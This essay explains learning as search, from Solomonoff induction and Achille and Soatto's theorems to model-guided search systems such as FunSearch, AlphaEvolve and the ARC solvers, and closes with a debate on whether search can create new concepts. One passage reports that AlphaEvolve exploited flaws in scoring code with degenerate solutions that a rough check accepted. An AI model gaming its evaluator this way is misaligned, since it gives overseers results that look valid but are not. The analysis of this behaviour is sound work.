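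The easier task helped because both solutions use the same instructions for defining a procedure that calls itself. The successful Hanoi program starts with three instructions that make the instructions from the earlier solution more likely. Choosing these three takes about 8 bits, but they shorten the code for the rest of the program from about 44 bits to 25. The net saving of 11 bits makes the program about 2,000 times as probable, and Schmidhuber puts the speed-up at roughly 1,000 times.

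Schmidhuber had also helped by making the instructions for each task easy to reach. He calculates that if he had allowed only the seven instructions that the core of the Hanoi program uses, its probability would have been about one in a million. That is about 13,000 times higher than the probability OOPS reached by learning, so a well-chosen hint from a person would have helped more than the experience did.

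People must also supply the easier tasks that lead up to the final one, because the system does not invent them itself. A badly chosen series can take longer than the final task alone. Each new step must also be small. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limit, might find a program with 200 new bits in a minute, but one that needed 300 would be out of reach for centuries.

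### Information as speed

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, turn Solomonoff's idea into theorems that also apply to language models. In their account, a solution h is a series of T steps, such as a chain of thought, and a model gives it a probability ν(h). They define the time needed to find it as

τ = T/ν(h).

Dividing by the probability prevents lucky guesses from looking like real savings. Suppose someone searching for an n-bit input guesses the first k bits and tries every possibility for the rest. Each attempt takes only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps, but one attempt in 2ᵏ succeeds, so τ is 2ⁿ whatever k is. Achille and Soatto also show that a systematic search can reach h in about 2τ steps.

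The code length of h is −log₂ ν(h) bits, the same link between length and probability as in Solomonoff induction. Their main results are:

- If a better model shortens the code for h by d bits, the search becomes 2ᵈ times faster.
- The base-2 logarithm of the speed-up from training on data D equals the information that D and h share. This is the code length of h before training minus its code length afterwards.
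- This logarithm is at most K(q), the length in bits of the shortest program for q, where q is the process that generates both the training data and the new task.

The first two results follow almost directly from the definition of τ, because shortening a code by d bits multiplies the probability by 2ᵈ. The limit K(q) holds because the past solutions and the new one are separate samples from q. The past ones therefore help only by providing information about q, and they can't provide more than a full description of it. If 20 bits describe q completely, no amount of data can speed up the search by more than a factor of about a million.

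On this account, a learner has little to gain in a simple world. If solutions were random samples from Solomonoff's distribution, which takes only a few lines to define, past solutions would almost never help with new ones. The no-free-lunch theorem describes a similar situation, in which one result gives no clue about the next.

Human writing seems to be much richer. Achille and Soatto rely on Hilberg's law, an empirical pattern in which the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text grows roughly as n^0.8, where n is their length. One explanation is that texts draw on an unlimited stock of facts, a few of which come up constantly and most very rarely. More text then keeps revealing new facts, though each new one is needed less often. In reasoning, the facts might be theorems or procedures that a solver can call by name.

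If this pattern holds, training on n tokens (words or parts of words) speeds up the search for a solution of T tokens by a number of bits equal to

T^β − βT/n^(1−β), with β about 0.8.

Ignoring constants, a 1,000-token solution gains about 201 bits from a million tokens of training and 239 bits from a billion, out of a maximum of 251. Training on a thousand times as much data adds only 38 bits, but that would make the search about 270 billion times faster.

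### A 200-bit solution

Suppose an untrained model gives a solution a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, and training raises this to 2⁻³⁰. The gain is 170 bits, which makes the search 2¹⁷⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁵¹, times faster. At a billion tests a second, the search takes about one second instead of 5 × 10⁴³ years.

These 170 bits are the size of only about 21 characters of text, but they have to be about a solution that nobody has seen yet. A library of reusable parts could supply them. Suppose the solution consists of five procedures that take 40 bits each to write out, or 200 bits in all. If the learner has built a library of 64 common procedures from earlier problems, including these five, it can name each one with 6 bits, or all five with 30, and the search only has to find the right combination.

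If the library lacks one of the five procedures, the learner has to write it out in full. The code is then at least 64 bits long (four names of 6 bits each and one procedure of 40 bits), and the search takes about 580 years. A model of past solutions therefore helps far more with new combinations of familiar parts than with a new part.

The formula for τ also leaves out how much computation each step takes. A large neural network may need a billion times as many operations to propose a candidate as a program that just enumerates them. That would cancel about 30 of the 170 bits. The network would still need far less computation than blind search to find a 200-bit solution, but it would need more to find a 25-bit one.

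### Verifiers and savants

These theorems assume that the solver has a verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a computer program. Achille and Soatto call this setting "admittedly narrow". Most real problems also involve uncertainty that only data can reduce. The theory also does not cover cases where the solver has to learn the reward.

This restriction matters because the five premises are meant to cover all learning. When several rules fitted the numbers 1, 2, 4, no verifier could determine whether the next value was 8, 7 or 1. A faster search would have found all three rules sooner, but it would not have shown which one to believe.

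Achille and Soatto warn that a solver with enough computing power may learn very little, even when a verifier exists. In chess, a search through all possible moves eventually finds the best one without any training. If a system is rewarded only for correct answers, with no penalty for computation, learning anything beyond a universal search doesn't increase its reward. Achille and Soatto call such systems savants.

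How much a system must learn depends on how many tests it can run. To find the 200-bit solution within 2³⁰ tests, it needs 170 bits of relevant information from its training. With 2¹⁰⁰ tests it needs 100 bits, and with 2²⁰⁰ it needs none. Graphs of accuracy against model size can therefore mislead, because the accuracy may come from extra search. Achille and Soatto propose subtracting a penalty for time from the reward, so that the system has to learn in order to score well.

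Exhaustive search is infeasible when the solution is 200 bits long, but 10,000 processors that each tested a billion candidates a second could go through all 60-bit solutions in about 32 hours. A high score on problems with short, easily checked solutions is therefore weak evidence of learning unless we also know how much computation it took.

### Networks trained on random programs

Another approach is to train a network to imitate Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. They trained networks to predict each symbol of a program's output, up to 256 symbols, from the preceding symbols alone. Random sampling favours short programs, as Solomonoff's coin flips do, so a network has to favour simple rules to predict well across all the outputs.

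In theory, the predictions approach a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time, if the data is unlimited and the network can represent the result. The experiments used five types of network in three sizes, each trained on 64 million sequences. Larger networks generally predicted better. On simpler data for which the best possible predictor is known, the largest transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network with a built-in memory) nearly matched it.

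The networks performed worse outside their training conditions. Transformers did poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the transformers trained on random programs were only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

One likely reason is that few random programs do anything useful. Grau-Moya and colleagues got 137 times as many interesting programs by changing how they sampled, but a random program is still very unlikely to resemble a task that people care about. They note that large language models have an advantage because they learn from text that people wrote.

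Achille and Soatto's result doesn't rule out learning from this training, even though Solomonoff's distribution takes only a few lines to define, because their limit measures the length of a description and ignores how long it takes to compute. The networks had to learn a fast way to do what would take enormous numbers of program runs if done by following the definition, and a newly initialised network is far from able to do that.

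Sterkenburg's *solomonoff induction* later questioned the goal of approximating the ideal. He argues that because no version a computer can run keeps the ideal's universal success, advice to approximate it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it is more useful to ask which hypotheses a learner favours and on what kinds of data that preference works.

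## Experiments with model-guided search

A language model can act as the learned distribution over hypotheses that the fourth premise requires. It proposes programs, proofs or answers, and a verifier keeps the ones that work. Such searches have broken mathematical records and nearly solved a well-known set of rule-finding puzzles, but they work best where checking a candidate takes little computing power.

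### FunSearch

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first well-known system of this kind, FunSearch, in December 2023. One problem they gave it was to find large cap sets, which are collections of points with no three on a line. In the eight-dimensional version, each point is a string of eight digits that are each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The largest cap set previously known in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

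The 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible collections are too many to search directly, so FunSearch searched for a short Python function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. Checking the result is quick because any two points determine the third on their line, so a set of 512 points needs only 130,816 checks.

In FunSearch, a language model trained on code was given a few of the best functions so far and wrote a new one. *The Little Scientist* (2026) puts a run at two million programs and $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program.

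Two million tests are enough to try every program of about 21 bits, which is less than three characters of text. The function that built the 512-point set is far longer, so the model must have narrowed the search greatly. Nobody can calculate by how much, because the number of other functions that would have worked is unknown.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs that each encode a possible solution. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of code, whereas FunSearch rewrote a single function. According to DeepMind, it needs thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch.

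One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record for a method that extends to larger matrices was 49, set in 1969.

Later systems have needed even fewer candidates. ShinkaEvolve used 150 samples to find a record packing of 26 circles in a square. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, for a total of $28. Its system is a single Python script that calls a model once per round.

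These counts leave out most of the search, because each candidate in the circle-packing system is itself a program that searches. The first was a standard numerical optimiser, which starts from many random arrangements and improves each in small steps. The model's task was to write a better optimiser, so a single sample could lead to millions of arithmetic steps that take little computing power and don't involve the model.

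*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) builds this division of labour into its design. Its model writes one routine to create a starting arrangement, one to improve it in small steps, and one to shake it. The system then alternates between improving and shaking, which can free a search stuck in a local optimum. It found new best packings of 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons inside a larger hexagon. It also improved most of 90 spherical codes, which are sets of points spread out over a sphere, by up to 2.4 per cent.

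The most important test of the fourth premise compares model-guided search with unguided search on the same budget, and researchers often omit it. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that improve code or settings for recommending and ranking items. None of the 27 had been compared with a random search on an equal budget. DeepMind tested a version of AlphaEvolve that always started from the same initial program instead of building on its results, and this version did worse than the full system. But the same model proposed the candidates in both versions, so the test measured the value of the evolutionary loop rather than that of the model.

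Comparisons between designs are also fragile. *Lineage Is Memory* describes an experiment by Oved and colleagues in which the ranking of strategies could reverse when the budget changed. *TurboEvolve* (2026) points out that results vary so much from run to run that confirming an improvement is expensive. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared its system with two open ones on matched budgets and did better on six of nine problems, a modest lead.

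The records are better evidence. People had worked on many of these problems for years with ordinary optimisers, so the model probably added something those optimisers lacked. It is much less clear which part of each system produced the improvement.

### An ARC puzzle

In all these problems, somebody had already defined a score. The ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, test general rule-finding better because the solver has to work out the rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid.

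Here is a very simple puzzle of this kind with 3 × 3 grids:

- In the first example, a red square in the top left corner moves to the bottom left corner.
- In the second example, a red square at the right end of the middle row moves to the bottom right corner.
- The test grid has a blue square in the middle of the top row and a red square at the right end of the middle row.

The first example fits at least four rules: coloured squares fall to the bottom, the grid flips upside down, the grid makes a quarter turn anticlockwise, or the bottom left corner always ends up red. The second example fits only the first of these. A flip would have kept the square in the middle row, and a quarter turn would have moved it to the middle of the top row. The answer to the test therefore has the blue square in the middle of the bottom row and the red one in the bottom right corner.

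Real puzzles use larger grids and harder rules. Case and Danger note in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that each puzzle has two to six examples and its own rule, and that people take a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt. The examples serve as a verifier, because a computer can run a proposed rule on each "before" grid and compare the result with the "after" grid. This check takes little computation but is incomplete, since a wrong rule can fit every example.

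### Enumeration, sampling and reasoning

Johan Sonder Wind won the first ARC contest in 2020 by enumeration. Wind wrote 142 operations on grids, such as cropping and reflecting, and a program that tried short chains of them until one fitted the examples. This solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. A computer can quickly test all 2.9 million chains of three operations, but there are 8 trillion chains of six, which would take 95 days per puzzle at a million tests a second.

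ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, uses this growth to make brute-force search harder. Its designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of the new ones combine two or more rules. Wind's program scores 1.6 per cent on it.

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. Greenblatt's system ran the programs on the puzzle's examples to choose among them. It solved 50 per cent of a public set of the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Wind's program could not have covered all 20,164 chains of two operations with only 8,000 tests.

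Reasoning models came next. They write a long chain of thought before answering, in which they can propose a rule, compare it with the examples and try another. Much of the search therefore takes place inside a single response.

The table compares methods on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzle sets differ slightly, so small differences in score mean little.

| Method | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Wind's enumeration (written in 2020) | 1.6% | $0.13 |
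| Case and Danger: evolution with hand-written guides (2026) | 13.3% | $0.000035 |
| Winner of the 2025 contest: trained network | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: reasoning model (late 2025) | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think: reasoning model (February 2026) | 84.6% | $13.62 |

The figures for the 2025 contest and Claude Opus 4.5 come from ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contests. Case and Danger's program uses no neural network. It searches for the program that compresses the examples best, using hand-written pattern detectors to suggest which changes to try. Its low cost shows that good guidance doesn't require a large model. But people wrote those detectors with ARC puzzles in mind, much as they designed convolutional networks for images.

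By the end of 2026, high scores had also become cheap. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model of 176 billion weights. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs, and another step inspects and revises their answers. The run used four processors for twelve hours. If it covered the contest's 240 hidden puzzles, each puzzle took 12 processor-minutes, which costs about 14 cents at a rental price of $0.70 per processor-hour. The 2025 winner had spent a little more per puzzle and scored 24 per cent.

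The budget barely changed that year, so most of the improvement came from better proposals and better use of them. Frieder attributes the result to many design, training and engineering choices rather than any single component.

### Where the three versions stand

ARC-AGI-1 is close to solved. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96 per cent in February 2026, at about $7 per puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the two people who attempted the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

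Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have also risen. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 per cent on the private puzzles in the 2026 contest, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the examples with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed, so a system that tried everything would score badly even if it eventually won.

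Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on these games rose from 0.51 per cent in March to 7.78 per cent in July. Their system, Schema, has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. On the public games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent by itself and 95.35 per cent with Schema. This slightly overstates the gain, because Schema replayed low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

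Schema uses the record of past moves as its verifier. It rejects any rule that would have predicted the wrong grid at an earlier step, and testing a rule requires no new moves. Tycho, another system that tests its rules this way, completed the public demonstration games with a score of 100 per cent at a cost of $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

Part of the difficulty had been memory, because a learner that forgets which rules it has rejected has to test them again. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

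The same effect appeared with a stronger model in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's best score as 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent when it also kept its hidden reasoning. The first run cost about $26,000 and the second about $19,000. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent with notes alone and 100 per cent with hidden reasoning as well, and that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with notes alone, at 81.2 per cent.

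GPT-6 Astra's results do not look like brute force. In the runs where it kept its reasoning, at the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. In the runs where it kept only its notes, that setting was also the cheapest, at $26,098. Turning reasoning off cost $49,791 and lowered the score to 35.2 per cent. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game.

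### How success grows with more samples

If each sample solves a problem with probability p, then k samples include at least one solution with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1 per cent, a few hundred samples nearly always include a solution.

Success on a whole set of problems usually grows much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On a set of real software faults, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9 per cent with one sample to 56 per cent with 250. Across several kinds of task, coverage often rose by roughly the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the number of samples by the same factor.

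The likely reason is that problems vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a test has five equal groups of problems, and one sample has a 1 in 10 chance of solving a problem in the first group, 1 in 100 in the second, and so on down to 1 in 100,000 in the fifth. A thousand samples solve nearly all of the first two groups, most of the third and few of the rest. Ten times as many samples solve roughly one more group's worth of problems, which adds about 20 percentage points to the score.

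The ARC results fit this pattern. Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score. At that rate, reaching 85 per cent would have taken about 26 million programs per puzzle, compared with the 8,000 used to reach 50 per cent. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling.

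More computing power also made little difference to scores in the 2024 contest. The best score on limited hardware rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent that year, and ARC Prize (2024) notes that scores were similar on a separate leaderboard that allowed about 1,000 times the compute.

Sampling from a fixed model therefore still takes exponential computing time, although much less than enumeration. Training the model to answer correctly more often reduces the number of samples needed on every later attempt.

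### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to make right answers more likely, but the parity experiments showed that it only works if the model already succeeds sometimes.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether this training does more than make a model's existing answers more likely. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the original models usually solved more problems when given hundreds of samples. The training had made some solutions more likely at the expense of others that occasionally worked.

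Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion the same year in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and took steps to keep its answers varied. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt.

These findings are compatible. A short round of training on familiar problems mostly changes which known solutions come first, while long and varied training can produce solutions that the original model would almost never reach. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the original model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It would produce the whole solution once in ten billion samples, too rarely for any experiment to detect. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the whole solution appears in about 35 per cent of samples.

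Whether such a solution is "new" depends partly on the definition, because a language model assigns nearly every string some tiny probability. The amount of computing a search needs depends less on this distinction than on how much the solution's probability changes. Raising that probability from one in ten billion to one in three is a gain of about 32 bits, even if the original model could in principle have written the solution.

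Some systems now train the model during the search. *FrugalEvo* (2026) lists two successors of AlphaEvolve, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, that use reinforcement learning to improve the proposer while it works on a problem. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms do something similar with much simpler models.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 an AI model helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem that brute force would almost certainly not have solved. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, two points that are close enough together always land in different places. The conjecture was that such a map can always be reversed,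 which would mean that distant points always land in different places too.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables on 20 July. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. Anyone can check this by hand, and Ramos and colleagues verified the example with a computer proof checker.

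Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao notes that a map of this kind would normally have to satisfy 1,299 equations, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients. The map has three such polynomials, which gives 360 coefficients, still far fewer than the number of equations. Tao judged it highly unlikely that brute force would find a solution.

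A rough count supports this. Written out in full, the map has 16 terms, whose coefficients are whole numbers between −12 and 12. There are about 3 × 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 16 terms from the 360 available and give each a coefficient in that range, which is about 164 bits. At a billion maps a second, trying them all would take about 10³³ years. Some other maps in that space are equivalent to the same counterexample, but far too few to make the search feasible.

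The right mathematical language makes the search much shorter. Tao explains the map as the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, and the map sends three points to the same place because a typical cubic splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three different ways. Two restrictions reduce the five coefficients of the factors to three free numbers. One of these restrictions has only three essentially different forms, one of which works. Somebody who already had this construction in mind could have tried all three in an afternoon.

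However, mathematicians worked out this explanation afterwards, and Tao's post does not cover how Fable reached the map. Fable may have taken a similar route, or it may have tried a great many candidates with computer algebra. The result shows that model-guided search can find a solution far beyond the reach of enumeration, but not how many attempts the model needed.

### The unit distance disproof

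More is known about how a model solved the unit distance problem, though none of it is quantitative. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The result, as stated in Computational Complexity (2026), is that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof.

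A simple scoring program can easily count the unit distances in one set of points, but it could not have verified this result, which covers infinitely many sets. The search had to find a proof, which experts then had to read.

In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who contributed to a companion paper, said AI systems can try all known methods and also keep going for longer in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. The tools already existed, but their use on this problem appears to be original.

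These comments suggest a long search through combinations of known methods, the kind of search in which a library of familiar parts helps most. But they don't give the number of failed attempts or the amount of compute used. Both figures are also missing for the 3-SAT algorithm that a Claude model found in October. Companies also have more reason to announce successes than failures, so these results show what the method can do but give little evidence of how often it works or how much compute it needs on a typical open problem.

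### Without a cheap verifier

Brown and colleagues also tested models without a verifier. The models attempted mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose above 95 per cent. But the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one or asking another model to score the answers, stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

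Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones. If one candidate in a million is right, then a million candidates give one right answer and about 10,000 wrong ones that pass. Taking more samples doesn't change that ratio. If the statistical model proposing the candidates improves until one in ten is right, then 1,000 candidates give 100 right answers and 9 wrong ones that pass, so about 92 per cent of the accepted answers are right. A better model can therefore work with a worse verifier, while a search that relies on huge numbers of samples needs a verifier that almost never accepts a wrong answer.

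Cost is also a problem. If an expert charged $100 to judge each candidate, checking FunSearch's two million programs would have cost $200 million.

Someone has to write the scoring program, and this can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The experts spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems in 2025, found it very good at exploiting flaws in the scoring code, for example with degenerate solutions that a rough check accepted. A search for the highest score will find such flaws whenever they are easier to reach than a real solution.

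Much ordinary work has no scoring program. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even GPT-6.2 Astra, which had scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

This contrast fits what the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that such models probably perform best where answers can be verified. ARC Prize likewise cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But Epoch's tasks also differ from the games in other ways, such as the background knowledge they need, so the lack of a verifier may explain only part of the gap. A fairer test would give the same models the same kind of work with and without a reliable way to check it.

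## Whether search can supply new concepts

In most experiments so far, a person chose the space of candidates to search. FunSearch looked for functions that rank points, and Wind's ARC program combined 142 operations that Wind had written. Some critics object that intelligence consists mainly of making the concepts that define a useful space, and that these experiments left that work to people.

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, an essay on creativity in AI, uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in new ways, exploratory creativity works within an existing set of rules, and transformational creativity changes the rules. The critics accept that search can achieve the first two kinds but doubt that it can achieve the third.

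### What a new concept changes

Asvin G. (2025), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, gives the example of deciding whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. Trying arrangements teaches us almost nothing, since each failure rules out only that arrangement. But if we colour the squares in the usual way, the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

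Asvin G. calls colouring an explicit concept because it adds a new move (counting colours) to the language of the problem. An implicit concept, such as a chess player's intuition, only changes which existing moves a solver tries first. The statistical model in the fourth premise also only changes which existing moves are tried first, and Asvin G. argues that no improvement in pruning would take a solver from placing dominoes to counting colours.

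This is too strong for a single small problem, which exhaustive search can settle. Another of the essay's examples is the puzzle of whether a walker in Königsberg could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. A computer can try all 645,120 ways to order the bridges and choose a direction for each in under a second. Leonhard Euler instead counted the bridges at each landmass. A walker who enters a landmass must leave it again, so every landmass except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. All four had an odd number, so the walk is impossible. Euler's method also works for a city with 30 bridges, where an exhaustive search would have to try about 3 × 10⁴¹ sequences.

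Theorists have proved that the right concept can make proofs about the chessboard exponentially shorter. Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis showed in 2001 that in resolution, the proof system behind most satisfiability programs, the shortest proof grows exponentially with the width of the board. Short proofs exist if the system may also define new variables in terms of old ones. A search in this richer system can therefore include making a definition as an ordinary step, but nearly all the possible definitions are useless.

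### Copying an idea and having it

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen distinguishes two ways a mind can get an idea. It can copy the idea, or it can develop its own understanding of it, even if somebody else had the idea first. Benson-Tilsen calls the second way "originary". On this account, children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and attach the word to it later, while language models take the concept from text by people who already have it.

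Tsvi adds that text records little of how people find ideas. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out their false starts and abandoned half-formed thoughts, so a model that imitates their writing does not learn how they found the proof. Abram replies that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers goes beyond imitation, and expects that a model that keeps improving at proofs will at some point have to invent abstractions for the problem it is working on.

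Kaarel, a researcher who posts as kaarelh, gives an example of how people make concepts deliberately. A mathematician may start from the theorems that a definition should make true, and look for something that satisfies them. Gradient descent would be unable to find many of the definitions found this way, because it needs a path of small improvements.

The zero power of 2 is a simple case of a requirement determining a definition before anyone has used it. If 2³ means three 2s multiplied together, 2⁰ has no obvious meaning. But if we want the rule 2ᵃ × 2ᵇ = 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ to hold for zero too, 2⁰ × 2³ must equal 2³, so 2⁰ must be 1.

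This is still a search, but the solver can check the concept itself, separately from the proof. Suppose a definition takes 30 bits to write down and the proof that uses it takes another 20. A solver that can check only finished proofs may have to try 2⁵⁰ pairs of definition and proof, which takes 13 days at a billion a second. If it can also test whether a definition is the right one, it needs at most 2³⁰ tests for the definition and 2²⁰ for the proof, which take about one second at the same rate. Thinking about which concept to make can therefore save most of the search, provided the solver knows what the concept has to do.

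### Containing a concept and reaching it

A common reply to the objection is that the space of all programs already contains every computable concept. Large networks similarly contain circuits for a vast range of functions. On this view, nobody has to create the concept of colouring, because it is already in the space.

Tsvi anticipated this reply and answered that what matters is the part of the space training can reach, since real systems do not pick the best of all circuits of a given size. Abram accepted this and agreed that the important concepts must be both available in that part and favoured by the training data. They thought their disagreement probably centred on these two conditions. Abram thought near-term systems could meet both, while Tsvi saw no good evidence that they would.

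The parity experiments support the distinction, because the networks could represent rules that they failed to learn without labelled steps. If we know only that a space contains a concept, we know very little about how long a search will take to find it.

Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, tried to estimate how long. Raj's thesis, which fits the no-free-lunch theorem, is that no learner is efficient in every environment. To learn efficiently, it has to start with some relevant building blocks, which Raj calls "microconcepts", and without outside help only slow evolutionary search can supply them. The estimate goes as follows:

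- A learner with human abilities needs 400 million bits at the start, which is within the range of estimates for the useful information in the human genome.
- Each improvement requires finding 30 correct bits at once, so it takes about a billion trials.
- Testing a complete learner takes 25 years, and testing a partial one takes proportionately less.

This search takes about 170 million years if it tests a billion learners at a time. The learner it produces then needs 25 years to learn what a person learns.

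The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If each improvement needed 40 correct bits instead of 30, the same population would take about 130 billion years. Raj's principles are also hypotheses, and they concern learners that get no help. Engineers can borrow ideas from brains and from one another, and they can test most designs in far less than 25 years. The estimate is more useful as a measure of how much a learner gains from its starting concepts than as a forecast for AI.

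### Whether local search is enough

Participants in another online exchange disagreed about whether a learner that only adjusts its current best hypothesis could match the way people make hypotheses. One pointed out that someone who hears an ambiguous remark thinks of two meanings and asks a question to decide between them. Scientists similarly design experiments to decide between rival theories. A learner that settles for the good model that is easiest to find could do neither, so if local search were this limited, it could not produce human-level intelligence.

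The other participant thought that gradient descent was too weak to do science directly but strong enough to find a network that does science. In this participant's view, local search had already produced general intelligence once, presumably through evolution, so the only question was efficiency. The first participant partly agreed, because training can change the weights in small steps while the trained network compares very different models of the world each time it runs.

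This also answers part of Asvin G.'s argument that a language model's concepts stay fixed while it works on a problem because its weights do not change. Fixed machinery can still handle changing concepts. In notes posted as kh, Kaarel gives the example of a circuit that simulates a computer step by step. One wire may always carry the contents of memory cell 13 at step 42, but what those contents mean depends on the program. Kaarel thinks a system for open-ended problems should be able to choose its own auxiliary questions as it goes, though a single pass through a transformer may be too simple for this.

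Systems that write programs while they work come closer to creating explicit concepts. Schema wrote the rules of an unfamiliar ARC game as code, which gave it functions it did not have at the start, and then used those rules to plan.

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to classify. The Jacobian counterexample is an object mathematicians could already describe. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that maps with either of the two required properties are easy to find, and that the challenge was to find one with both. The unit distance proof used existing tools in a new way. Abram warned that people can always redefine creativity as whatever AI has not yet done, and these results would be easy to dismiss in that way.

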